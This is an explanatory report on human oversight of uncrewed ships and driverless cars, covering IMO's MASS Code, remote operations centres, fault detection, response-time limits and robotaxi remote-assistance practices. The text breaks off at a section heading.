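# Human oversight of autonomous AI that controls uncrewed vehicles and other safety-critical systems

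## What human oversight means when no one is on board

Human oversight of an uncrewed machine is the work of the people responsible for it. The machine may be a ship, car or spacecraft, and it runs under software control with nobody on board who could inspect it, repair it or take the controls. It may still carry passengers, so a robotaxi with two people in the back seat counts as uncrewed. The overseers usually sit in a remote operations centre, where they monitor or operate some or all of the machine's functions. The survey company Ocean Infinity says in MarineLink's *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People*, "Uncrewed doesn't mean unattended." But the overseers have to make decisions from data, without observing the machine directly, and this causes most of the difficulty in overseeing it.

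Remote operators lose information that people on board get through their senses. An engineer in a ship's engine room can hear a bearing start to whine, smell smoke, or feel that a pipe is too hot, even if nobody foresaw these problems or fitted sensors for them. A remote operator responsible for the same engine room receives only the temperatures and pressures that a designer chose to measure and the ship managed to send, and can't hear the bearing if the designer left out a microphone.

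Michailidis, Barlow and colleagues, in *Enhance Engine Room Diagnostics Through Audio-Focused VR Simulation*, tested how much of this an engineer could recover remotely. They recorded the engine room of a ferry that runs between Southampton and the Isle of Wight and rebuilt it in virtual reality, with separate sound for each machine and a vibrating pack on the user's back. Seven engineers, with an average of 27 years' experience, did a routine health check without knowing whether the team had planted a fault. All seven correctly judged whether something was failing and where, and three named the exact fault. The sound often changed before temperature or pressure moved much.

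This evidence is encouraging but limited. The team created both the sounds and the readings, so the sound's head start may be partly a result of their design, and no comparison group worked without audio. The team also could not precisely reproduce smell, heat or whole-body vibration.

### Terms, and four ways to arrange oversight

The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (MASS Code) precisely defines most of the terms. It is a voluntary code from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, which invited governments to apply it from July 2026. A fault is "an abnormal condition that can cause an element or an item to fail". A failure is the loss of the ability to perform a specified function. The whining bearing is a fault, and if the pump seizes because of it, the pump has failed. The failure is silent if it triggers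 no alarm, so that the ship keeps reporting a healthy cooling system.

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system can work as intended. These include external conditions, such as wind and wave height, and internal ones, such as which components have already failed. The operational envelope covers the capabilities and limits of the whole ship, including those of all its autonomous functions. Fog may push a camera system out of its design domain while the ship, navigating by radar, stays inside its envelope. IMO treats this only as a degraded state. The ship should enter a fallback state, which its designers defined in advance, only when the ship as a whole cannot stay within its envelope. The equivalent term for road vehicles is a minimal risk condition, typically a stop at the side of the road.

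A remote operator is a qualified person who supervises or operates the machine from the remote operations centre. The role covers several different jobs. In remote control (called remote driving for cars), the person steers in real time. Under continuous supervision, the software steers while the person watches and can override it. In remote assistance, the machine continues to control itself and the person gives advice, often only when the machine sends a request. At Waymo, the robotaxi company, nobody continuously monitors the cars between requests. In operation without contact, the machine runs with no communication, either by design or because the link has been lost.

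Remote driving and remote assistance are easy to confuse because both can begin with the same request from the car. SAE (2021), the engineering body whose levels of driving automation the car industry uses, gave the example of a driverless car that is stuck behind a double-parked vehicle and must cross a double yellow line into oncoming traffic to get past. The car signals a person in the operations centre. It is remote driving if that person drives the car round the obstacle, and remote assistance if they only supply information or a suggested path and the car does the driving. BSI (2023), the British standards body, makes the same distinction and specifies that remote assistance does not include any immediate safety-critical intervention, so an assistant's role does not include stepping in to prevent a crash.

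One machine may pass through several of these arrangements in a single trip. *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) describes a ship whose bridge is empty on a calm night and has a full watch in port. Operation without contact is rarely permanent. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* notes that even deep-space probes need occasional intervention.

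### The path of evidence

Between a worn bearing and a person's decision to stop the engine lie five conversions:

physical condition → sensor → onboard estimate → message → display → human judgement

Information can disappear or change at every arrow.

Remote operators cannot observe some physical conditions because no sensor responds to them. In *Fault Management Metrics*, a paper that draws on work for NASA's Space Launch System rocket, Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues call the share that sensors can detect "coverage". The crude way to compute it is to divide the number of failure modes that some sensor could detect by the number that could defeat the goal in question. The better way weights each mode by its probability. Suppose that on a hundred voyages a pump fails three times through a worn bearing and once through a leaking seal, and only the seal has a sensor. Coverage is one half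 by count but one quarter by probability, and even a skilled operator could not detect the bearing failures from the seal's sensor.

A sensor that responds may still give a misleading reading. Engineers in the virtual engine room complained that a machine's readings disappeared as soon as they switched it off, whereas on a real ship the heat would linger at the sensor. A warm reading is therefore weak evidence that a pump is running. Sensors also drift, break and come loose.

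Onboard software then turns readings into an estimate of the machine's condition, usually by comparing them with a threshold. A threshold close to normal values catches more real failures but raises more false alarms, while one further away misses more failures but raises fewer false alarms. Someone has to choose the threshold, and the wrong number can be loaded by mistake. The estimate also leaves out detail. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a satellite that turns too slowly trips a single check, though the cause could be a stuck thruster valve, debris in a propellant line or a power failure at a valve. Without further diagnosis, the software passes on only "rotation rate low".

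The message can arrive late, incomplete or not at all. In *The Route to Autonomous Control*, a paper from the defence company L3Harris on uncrewed naval vehicles, Berenbaum observes that the gap between a vehicle's predicted and actual state can widen with each period out of communication. An old reading looks the same as a new one unless it has a timestamp.

Displays condense the information further because one person may be watching many machines. The overview page Berenbaum sketches shows each vehicle's health score beside its heading and mode of operation. That score can stay the same while one component gets worse and another recovers.

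The person comes last, and has to perceive the readings, understand what they mean together and project what will happen next. For *Situation awareness information requirement for marine engine room monitoring*, Han, Abeysiriwardhane and colleagues (2025) interviewed 31 senior ship's engineers to find out what information this requires. To judge whether a boiler makes enough steam, for example, an engineer combines the pressures at which it starts and stops, the target pressure, the current pressure and the load. An operator can see all these numbers on the screen and still not understand what they mean together. The study lists the information needed for each of nine types of machine and twelve systems.

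The losses compound. Johnson and colleagues multiply conditional probabilities because each step can only work on the failures that got through the step before, and the same arithmetic applies here. If five conversions each succeed 95% of the time, an invented and fairly generous figure, they end in a correct judgement about 77% of the time.

### Four sources of evidence

Operators can draw on four kinds of evidence, which differ mainly in how much of this path they avoid.

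A self-report is any statement about the machine's condition or actions that its own sensors and software produce, from an alarm to a written explanation. It travels the whole path from the machine to the person overseeing it. Fleets rely on self-reports because they are compact and take few resources to produce and send. However, the part that has gone wrong may be the part that produces the report. NASA's *Fault-Detection, Fault-Isolation, and Recovery (FDIR) Techniques* warns that built-in tests, the circuits with which equipment checks itself, can also fail, and that designers should guard against a recovery that acts on their erroneous output.

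Raw sensor data are the part of the telemetry (the measurements and status data that the machine sends) that onboard software has not interpreted. People can interpret these data themselves, without relying on the onboard estimate. In the ferry simulation, the engineers could scroll back through ten hours of sound, and several said they listened for a change rather than a particular noise. A fixed alarm threshold might miss such a change. However, raw data take up bandwidth and attention, and a broken sensor corrupts them as well as the self-report.

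An independent monitor is a device, program or outside observer that checks a machine without relying on the sensors and software it checks. For example, a shore radar can plot a ship's position without using the ship's own navigation system. Designers can easily overestimate how independent a monitor is. If it shares a power supply with the machine, one blown fuse can disable both. This is a common-cause failure, in which a single event disables several supposedly separate parts.

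Physical inspection lets a person judge a machine's condition directly. Crewed ships depend on it even when their engine rooms are unattended. The Motorship's *Check and detect* describes how an engineer has to go and investigate if an alarm sounds. The visit also tests the instruments. Michailidis and colleagues found that engineers commonly report not fully trusting the control data, because of regular false alarms and wrong readings, and use their senses to confirm it. An uncrewed ship loses that check until someone can board, and spacecraft mostly lose it permanently. NASA gives the absence of quick physical intervention as one reason automated fault detection is vital in space.

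### Enough time to matter

Good evidence is useless if it arrives too late. Oversight can prevent a harm only if

$$t_{detect} + t_{transmit} + t_{understand} + t_{act} < t_{harm}$$

where every term on the left includes its delays, and acting includes the time the machine needs to respond.

Rødseth and colleagues turn this into a test for approving ships. They define the maximum response time, $T_{MR}$, as the longest an operator will need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. The response deadline, $T_{DL}$, is the shortest time the automation can keep the operation safe by itself. An operator may leave the controls only if $T_{DL} > T_{MR}$. They suggest rough response times of one minute for someone who is awake but busy with another task, and twenty minutes for a crew that is asleep.

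Two ships four nautical miles apart and closing at 24 knots will meet in ten minutes. A large ship has to start turning before the last of those minutes. If it must start while the ships are still a mile apart, the operator has seven and a half minutes to respond, which is plenty for someone who was busy with another task but far too little for someone who was asleep.

A car at 35 mph (15.6 metres per second) covers about 8 metres in half a second, which is roughly how long a signal takes to travel from a Waymo car to an assistant abroad and back. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median delay of 250 milliseconds each way, or 150 for assistants in the United States. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a survey of seven American companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found average one-way delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds among those that answered. If the assistant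 also takes two seconds to understand the scene and respond, the car travels another 31 metres. No one in an operations centre could respond in time to help a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead, so the car's own software has to deal with it.

Rødseth and colleagues expect human supervision to suit ships better than cars, largely because most merchant ships move slowly and have room to manoeuvre. They add that a large ship is expensive enough, and can do enough damage, to justify paying people to watch it.

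The right-hand side of the inequality depends partly on design. A car that has stopped safely behind an obstacle can wait for advice, so a half-second delay no longer matters. But the machine must first detect that something is wrong. Rødseth and colleagues' test depends on automation that can calculate its own deadline and alert the operator in time, and if the automation fails silently, the operator gets no alert. NASA acknowledges in its software engineering guidance that some faults with catastrophic effects cannot be detected or isolated in time.

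Engineers, operators and regulators draw different conclusions from these limits. Some hold that a qualified person must supervise the machine throughout and be able to take over, which is broadly IMO's position for ships. Waymo and others prefer a machine that controls itself and requests help when it needs it. Others go further and want the machine to handle its own faults without people, though critics object that a crew should stay on board where it cannot. Some also argue that a machine should never be the only source of information about its own condition, whoever or whatever is in control.

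## The view that a qualified person must supervise and be able to take over

On this view, software may run a ship's engine and steer the ship around other traffic, but a qualified person, who can be ashore, must supervise the software and be able to take over. The fullest written version of this view is the MASS Code, which IMO adopted in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111). *MASS Momentum* (Kei, 2026) describes a shift in attention from fully unmanned ships to a range of supervised and remotely supported operations. Kei is a vice president of ABS, a classification society that checks ships against technical rules.

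The Code covers cargo ships only. *IMO Adopts MASS Code* (Morgan, 2026) reports that IMO will consider passenger ships once it has gained experience with the voluntary version. The provisions apply to individual functions, so they can cover a fully crewed ship if software runs its engine room. Nearly all of them use "should" rather than "must". They gain force when a flag state, the country that registers a ship, uses them to decide whether to approve that ship. In *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, an article for the classification society DNV, Kasimatis expects flag states to keep deciding case by case.

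### What operators must be able to do

IMO expects anyone responsible for operating the ship, on board or ashore, to be able to understand and interpret its systems' output, supervise those systems and verify their decisions where appropriate, and intervene or override them when necessary. Suppose the software cuts engine power because the cooling water is too hot. The operator should be able to see which temperature triggered the cut, check that the engine is now cooling, and restore power if the ship needs it to get clear of a tanker.

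The software has to enable operators to supervise and take over. It should give them accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous information, and show at any time how well each task is going. Operators should be able to take control quickly enough to keep risk and disruption low, and should get confirmation that their commands have worked.

For navigation, the override should also be simple, immediate and independent of the system it overrides, so that one computer crash is less likely to disable both. The machinery chapter has no matching clause.

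Operators should also get "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and assume responsibility. IMO neither gives a figure in minutes nor asks the designer for one. It asks only that operators have enough time to control the ship's functions according to the concept of operations, a document that sets out which functions the software performs, who supervises each of them and from where. Rødseth and colleagues' test would supply a standard by comparing the time an operator needs with the time the automation can keep the ship safe alone. Remote operators should also help test the systems in realistic scenarios before the ship gets its certificates, which would be a good opportunity to measure how long they take to assume responsibility.

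Under the Code's most demanding clause, operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions without risk to the task, because a ship operating without any human interaction has limitations. Much of the dispute about the Code is over how literally to read "always".

### Alerts, watches, links and records

Operators can take over in time only if they know they need to. Where practicable, IMO wants one alert for each situation rather than, for example, separate alarms for low flow, low pressure and high temperature when a cooling pump fails. The alert should give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and choose a response. Other workstations may show the alert, but only the operator in charge of the function should be able to acknowledge or silence it. The master, who commands the ship, should receive alerts at all times.

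A workstation that shows several ships should group alerts by ship and let the operator pass one ship's alerts to a colleague. In an emergency, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control until the emergency is over. A centre where one person normally looks after five ships therefore needs other people available at short notice.

Remote operators may keep a watch, a period of responsibility for monitoring the ship, without being on board. They need qualifications at least equal to those in the STCW Convention, the treaty on seafarers' training and watchkeeping. They also need training in remote operation and familiarity with the particular ship. The centre they work from should have enough operators to cover every watch and allow for rest, and should design their duties to keep them attentive. IMO sets no maximum number of ships per operator, leaving that to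 experiments and flag states.

The maintenance chapter calls for qualified people, on board or ashore, who can monitor faults, verify their causes and correct them. When someone boards to service a machine, the ship should prevent its own software and anyone ashore from starting that machine. This matters more on a ship that is normally empty, because a remote operator may not expect a technician to be working on the engine.

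The link between ship and centre should keep its full capacity after any single failure, which in practice requires a second route for the data. Designers should rank the data in advance, so that an engine alarm gets through before routine video if capacity drops. Operators should know the state of the link, which systems they can control and which location has control, since two locations should never have it at once. If the link becomes too poor, the ship may enter a fallback state. A failure at the centre should not leave the ship unsafe.

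Systems should store their data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct the whole operation, including the software's decisions. The flag state and accident investigators can ask for these records. *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), a joint paper by IACS (the classification societies' association), Spain, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, suggested giving port and coastal states access too, but IMO left those states out of the adopted text. If an uncrewed ship runs aground off a country's coast, that country will have to rely on its accident investigators or ask the flag state.

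### Certificates for the operations centre

A remote operations centre should hold a separate certificate for each ship it operates. Each certificate comes with a record of the concept of operations, any restrictions on the centre, and the performance of the communication links that the flag state has accepted. Surveyors test the centre and its compatibility with the ship before issuing the certificate. They return for periodic surveys and after major changes such as a software update that could affect compatibility. The certificate lapses if the centre misses a survey or the ship moves to another flag.

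Kasimatis considers this a significant change because maritime rules have mostly dealt with the ship itself, whereas now the centre, the link and the people at both ends need approval as one system. DNV sells this kind of assessment and so has a commercial interest, but the adopted text supports Kasimatis's reading. Under that text, if a centre loses its certificate for one ship, the flag state should review that ship's safety certificate and any other certificates it has issued to the same centre.

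IMO considers a centre whose operators are approved to control one ship. If the centre takes on a second, the flag state may need to review the assumptions behind the first approval, and the operator of the scheme should repeat the part of the risk assessment that the change affects.

A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose an operator needs four minutes to understand an alert and act on it, and each ship's automation can keep the ship safe without help for six. If two ships raise alerts together and the operator deals with them in turn, the second waits eight minutes, which is two minutes too long, even though each ship would have passed on its own. The centre could pass the second ship's alerts to another operator, but only if it has planned for one to be available.

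IMO deals with this planning through staffing documents. The centre needs a minimum safe manning document for each ship, and a centre with several ships also needs a master plan for watchkeeping and other tasks. Every flag state that issued one of the manning documents must approve the master plan, so a centre running one Norwegian and one Japanese ship would need approval from both countries.

### One engine fault, from degraded state to recovery

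An uncrewed cargo ship's main engine might have one cooling pump and one spare. The designers should already have listed the loss of a pump as a foreseeable malfunction and described the degraded state that follows.

A bearing in the first pump starts to wear. The chapter on machinery calls for measures to detect malfunctions, and each autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is still within its operational design domain. IMO does not specify how. It is stricter about fire, where the means of detection should be independent of the means of confirmation. If the pump's failure goes undetected, the rest of this sequence may not begin until the engine overheats.

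Suppose the ship does detect the failure when the first pump seizes, and the spare starts. The engine stays cool and the ship remains within its operational envelope, so it can continue its voyage in a degraded state. It should still raise an alert, because it no longer has a spare and another failure would be much more serious. A qualified person must then verify the cause and take corrective action. From ashore, they can reduce the load on the engine, choose a nearer port and send for a technician, but they can't replace the bearing.

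Now the spare pump starts to fail too. The engine has to slow down so much that the ship can no longer hold its course in the wind, which takes it outside its envelope. The ship should enter a fallback state that its designers have chosen and notify the remote operators. It might anchor in shallow water, or hold position with a separate thruster where the water is too deep to anchor, so the risk assessment may require more than one independent option. Software or a remote operator should be able to release the anchor, and the ship's machinery and power supply should support the fallback state even if the link is down.

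The designers should also define steps for entering the fallback state, staying in it safely and leaving it, and they should be able to test those steps. In this case, a technician might board and repair the pumps, and the ship could then return to its envelope and resume normal operation. A major repair to systems that support autonomous functions would require another survey.

The ship may also fail to reach its fallback state, for example if it drifts towards rocks because the anchor has jammed. IMO calls this an unsafe state, which should trigger a separate alert and a contingency plan that might include calling a tug. The ship needs emergency towing gear, and if there is no other way to deploy it quickly, software or a remote operator must be able to do so.

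The chapter on system design contains a drafting slip that could confuse a designer who follows this sequence. It puts "fallback state" in brackets after "reduced performance level", but the chapter on operations treats reduced performance as a degraded state while the ship stays within its envelope. A designer who relied on the system design chapter might make the ship stop and anchor as soon as it lost one pump.

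### The case for a responsible master ashore

IMO wants a human master to be responsible for the ship at all times, however it is operating. The master should be on board if anyone else is, and may otherwise work from the operations centre. Several masters may take charge during a voyage, but only one at a time, and each needs enough time to become familiar with the ship before taking over.

Part of the case for requiring a qualified supervisor is legal. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, da Luz describes two duties that the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) places on flag states. Article 94 requires a flag state to exercise effective control over its ships and to put each in the charge of a qualified master and officers. Article 98 requires it to make masters help people in danger at sea. Da Luz argues that the convention does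 not require the master to command from the bridge, so a master ashore could satisfy both articles. But a master ashore must still be able to carry out these duties. If an uncrewed ship passes a life raft, someone has to decide to turn back, and the people in the raft need a way to get aboard. The International Maritime Organization therefore asks for rescue equipment that works without a crew and a way for survivors to talk to the control centre ashore.

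Naming a single master also helps in practice, because a software supplier, a shipowner and an operations centre are then less likely to each assume that one of the others is dealing with a problem. The company's safety rules should preserve the master's overriding authority. A master who thinks the damaged pump makes the voyage unsafe can then stop the ship even if the company wants the cargo delivered on time.

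Shipmasters' and seafarers' organisations helped to shape these rules. The Council of the EU's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025) contains a draft submission to IMO from Germany. The listed co-sponsors include the International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations, the International Transport Workers' Federation, the Nautical Institute, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom. The draft still had tracked changes and open brackets, so it may not be the final position of every co-sponsor.

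The draft accepted that a master could work ashore, provided the master remained responsible in every mode of operation and was on board whenever other people were. Remote operators would need the same level of qualification as seafarers who do the equivalent job, to avoid a two-tier system. They also could not vouch for the safety of a task that someone has to check on board, such as working in an enclosed space. IMO adopted most of this, some of it nearly word for word.

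The co-sponsors, organisations that represent seafarers, rejected an earlier clause that would have let people on board overrule remote operators on safety. They argued that authority should not depend only on where someone is, and proposed clear lines of authority that would not undermine the master.

In the Council of the EU's document, the co-sponsors were more cautious about letting one master take responsibility for several ships. An IMO working group had supported the idea in principle without settling the conditions. The co-sponsors asked to keep existing manning principles in the voluntary Code and to study the idea during a later trial period. The adopted text allows each ship only one master at a time but doesn't stop a master from being responsible for several ships. The lack of such a limit weakens the practical case for a master ashore, because someone clearly responsible for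 six ships may still miss an alarm on one.

Responsibility for operating the ship is also different from legal liability. *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships* (Schuler, 2026) lists the master's legal role, remote operators' responsibilities and liability for autonomous decisions among the problems that IMO's earlier treaty review left unresolved. The Code answers much of the question about the master's role, but da Luz points out that it does not determine civil or criminal liability. If the master follows a misleading display and the ship hits a pier, national courts will still have to decide who pays for the damage.

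### Does human control contradict autonomy?

Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, argues that the Code seems to contradict itself, because it defines autonomous functions as ones that work without human intervention but requires humans to oversee and control them. Friedman asks whether any function can be completely autonomous in practice if a person must always be ready to take over. The requirement for minimum manning strengthens this doubt. Operations centres raise the same problem. Humans are no longer at the core of the operation if the centres' systems can respond to the ship without them, but the ship may not count as autonomous if people must operate the centres.

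Friedman worked from a draft because the final text was not yet public, and the adopted wording answers part of this. A draft in IACS's February 2026 paper described autonomous equipment as "controlled by automation without human assistance". The adopted IMO text describes equipment that can "determine control action(s) without human intervention" under specified conditions, and it distinguishes between performing an action and supervising it. So if software chooses the engine speed by itself while a person supervises, the function is still autonomous. The manning rules allow for "onboard crew and/or remote operators", so they do not require anyone on board.

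The word "always" is harder to defend. An operator can't take over when the link is down, and may not be able to when events move faster than a person can respond. The IMO provides for fallback states when communication is lost. Read literally, the clause therefore conflicts with other parts of the Code, which allow for times when taking over is impossible.

It is more sensible to read the clause in context, as telling designers how to divide functions between people and software. On this reading, they should give software a function only if a person can take it over in time, and they need a fallback state for periods when nobody can. They therefore have to build the capacity for human oversight into the ship and the centre.

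Da Luz defends this view. The main danger, in his account, is a "capability gap", in which someone is responsible for the ship but lacks the information, time, authority or means to control it. To oversee the software, a person must be able to judge whether its output is reliable under present conditions, not just receive or confirm it. They don't need to reconstruct every step of the computation, but they do need time to act and clear lines of authority. The records should show afterwards whether they had a realistic chance to intervene.

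This answers the charge of contradiction, but it makes the view depend on evidence from each ship. A surveyor can confirm that an override exists much more easily than that a tired operator who is also supervising three other ships will use it correctly. If the operator can't, the ship has been certified as having human control that it lacks in practice.

Removing the person would also create legal problems. Friedman notes that UNCLOS treats marine pollution as something humans do, so a spill caused entirely by software might fall outside the definition. He accepts that keeping a human role could help solve this, even if it made the system somewhat less autonomous.

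### The timetable for binding rules

IMO's schedule has already slipped. According to IACS's *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships) (Revision 4)*, IMO's committees originally aimed to finish a voluntary code in 2025 and a mandatory one in 2028. In May 2024 IMO revised its plan so that the mandatory code would enter into force in 2032, and in December 2024 it postponed completion of the voluntary code to 2026.

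The current timetable appears in IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026):

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | The voluntary Code took effect |
| December 2026 | The Maritime Safety Committee's 112th session is due to re-establish a working group, which will develop a framework for the experience-building phase |
| 2028 | Work on the mandatory Code is due to begin |
| By 1 July 2030 | IMO expects to adopt the mandatory Code |
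| 1 January 2032 | The mandatory Code is due to enter into force under SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety |

As of early October 2026, the experience-building phase still had no agreed framework because the December session had not yet met. Kasimatis defends the voluntary start, arguing that autonomous ships vary widely and that regulators need practical experience before they set binding rules.

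Da Luz wants trials of command transfers between centres, poor connections, competing alerts from several ships, software updates that change who does what, and attempts to override the software under time pressure. He expects near misses and failed interventions to be more informative than uneventful voyages. Companies have an obvious reason not to publicise those failures. The Code lets flag states and investigators request the logs, but it does not require companies to share them with the rest of the industry.

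## The view that the machine should ask for help when it needs it

Driverless-car companies mostly supervise by exception, with a car's software requesting remote assistance when it needs it. The IMO, by contrast, wants standing supervision for ships. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the remote assistants at Aurora, a driverless-truck company, to the dispatchers who already advise human truck drivers. Waymo rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow each flight from start to finish.

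### One request, step by step

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where cones in an unusual pattern clearly close or shift a lane, but the car's software can't determine which lane.

The software first has to detect when its uncertainty is high. One simple way is to assign a probability to each interpretation of the scene and send a request for help if the highest probability falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, for example, the software sends a request if it assigns 55% to the left lane being closed and 45% to the right. Waymo describes its trigger only in general terms, as an ambiguous situation in which the car may benefit from more context. It adds that a car may send a request even when its software could confidently proceed.

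A Motional robotaxi typically stops or slows to a very low speed, then sends a description of the situation and a proposed plan for a person to approve or change. A Waymo car keeps reassessing the scene while it waits for an answer. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent responds.

If the request is still open, Waymo's system assigns it to an available agent certified for that type of task. The agent can watch and rewind live video from the car's outside cameras, and also sees a 3D picture of what the software has detected. If the software has missed a cone, the cone won't appear in the 3D picture, but the agent may still see it on the video.

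The agent then answers the question, here by saying which lane the cones close. In harder cases, the agent can direct the car to a particular lane or draw a path for it to consider. In one of Waymo's examples, a car on a narrow, blocked street had to make room for a truck. The car's software normally avoids private driveways, so an agent had to suggest using one.

Finally, the software checks the answer against what the sensors currently detect, and accepts, delays or rejects it. One Waymo car waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it, and moved once the road was clear. If advice doesn't solve the problem, the car stays where it is and the company sends someone to collect it. Waymo says the time from request to answer averages "a matter of seconds".

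### About 43 cars for each agent

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, but neither the number of agents nor the fleet size measures the workload well.

Some of the 3,000 cars are always charging, parked or in for cleaning or repair. The fleet drove about four million miles a week, or roughly 23,800 miles every hour. Assuming an average speed of 15 mph, about 1,590 cars were moving at a typical moment, or 23 per agent. At 20 mph, it would be 17 per agent. Both are averages over the whole week, so the number at rush hour would be higher.

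The 70 agents include the Event Response Team, which deals with collisions, police and towing, and agents who check whether a car is clean or a passenger is still inside. Fewer than 70 are therefore free to advise a car at a blocked junction.

The fleet has since grown. Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) describes a plan to expand fivefold by the end of 2027, which implies about 4,000 cars in October 2026. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) puts the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500. Waymo's public staffing figure still dates from February, so dividing the new fleet by that figure would give a misleading ratio. At 43 cars per agent, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 470 agents on duty, but the actual number will depend on how often the cars need help.

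### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat, asked seven companies that question and 13 others on 3 February 2026. The next day, a Waymo executive told a Senate hearing that some of the company's agents work in the Philippines (The Straits Times, *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino 'response agents' for help*, 2026). The table combines information from the companies' letters with the delays that Markey's office collected.

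| Company | Can a remote person move the vehicle? | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140; 500 at worst |
| Motional | No | 300 from car to centre, 80 back |
| Nuro | No | 200 |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | A stopped car can be prompted to move at 2 mph | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
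| Zoox | No | 333 at worst |

Waymo's narrow exception applies when a car stops partly in a lane of a fast road. A specially trained agent in the United States can then prompt it to creep onto the shoulder at a fixed steering angle. Waymo says nobody has used this outside training.

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that permits remote driving, as SAE defines it. Once other options have failed, an operator can take direct control of a car moving at 2 mph or less, if the car's software grants access. Tesla says in its letter that this lets it move a car out of a compromising position without waiting for a first responder or its own field staff. Delay matters much more for remote driving than for remote advice. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph a car travels 1.3 metres in that time, or 2.7 metres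 if the operator's command takes another 300 milliseconds to reach the car. Tesla says its system checks the quality of the connection before accepting commands, but it gave no figure for delay.

Markey asked how long a car waits before a person starts dealing with its request, and how long the car then takes to carry out an instruction. Most of the other companies reported only the time a signal spends in transit. The wait for a free agent could matter far more, as it did during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when requests arrived faster than agents could answer them.

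About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Markey's office objects that these agents haven't passed an American driving test. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, asked the Transportation Department to investigate the practice. Waymo replies that it teaches the agents local road rules, tests them on each type of request and keeps the most complex emergencies for its American team. The worry about road rules is more serious than the worry about the extra 100 milliseconds of delay, because an agent who misunderstands an American road sign will give the wrong answer even over a fast connection.

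### How often people help

All seven companies refused to say how often their assistants intervene. Waymo and May Mobility called the figures confidential business information. May Mobility added that companies don't measure them in a standard way, so comparisons could mislead. Waymo also argued that a raw count of requests is a poor measure of its software, since the cars resolve most of them without help.

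Motional's letter gave a breakdown of its remote interactions but not the total number. Unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of the interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This suggests that Motional's software has become better at getting around obstacles, but the share could have fallen even if the total had risen.

Data from California partly measure how often robotaxis need help. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2024) began requiring robotaxi companies to report "stoppage events". In a January filing to the commission, Waymo (2026) describes these as stops of at least 120 seconds in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts 161,824 remote assistance stops in the state in the third quarter of 2026, or about four per 100 rides and one for every 206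 miles.

These are probably the stoppage events in the commission's rule. If so, they leave out every request that an agent settled within two minutes. They may also include stops where the car would have moved off without help. Waymo points out that nobody can be certain the help was necessary unless an expert reviews each case.

Waymo told Markey that better software had "materially reduced" requests per mile over time and that it expected this to continue. The rate of stops in California was 4.9 per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026, but two quarters are too few to disprove Waymo's claim. If the rate stays flat, five times as many miles will produce five times as many stops, and Waymo will have to hire more agents or let cars wait longer.

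### Rules on remote assistance

No federal standard governs remote assistance in the United States. On 31 March, Markey (2026) asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to investigate remote assistance. He accepted that assistants "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. The Transportation Department published a national strategy for automated vehicles in September, but it creates no binding obligations, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). The strategy promises early work on performance standards for automated driving. Zoox operates under an NHTSA exemption that expressly permits remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements, but these requirements apply only to Zoox.

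The companies otherwise follow voluntary guidance. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published a best practice in 2023 that separates assistance from driving, as SAE and BSI do. In 2025, Waymo paid the certification firm TÜV SÜD to audit its policies and practices, and the firm confirmed that they followed this document. Working conditions still vary widely. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

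California has gone further than the federal government. Zoox says it trains its assistants to meet requirements set by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. On 30 September 2026 the governor signed Senate Bill 1246, most of which takes effect on 1 July 2028. It regulates where remote drivers work and how they are licensed, and requires companies to have technicians who can attend incidents in person. It also penalises companies whose cars block first responders. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the penalty applies when the blockage lasts more than 30 minutes.

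The bill's scope seems to have narrowed as it passed through the legislature. A Senate analysis from the spring, California Legislature's *SB 1246* (2026), describes requirements for both remote assistants and remote drivers. Legal 500's summary of the signed law mentions location and licensing rules only for drivers. If those rules do cover only drivers, remote assistants would be regulated more lightly than people who steer a car remotely, even at 2 mph, although an assistant's advice can also send a car into the wrong lane. Waymo could then keep using agents in the Philippines, since they only give advice.

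### The companies' case against constant watching

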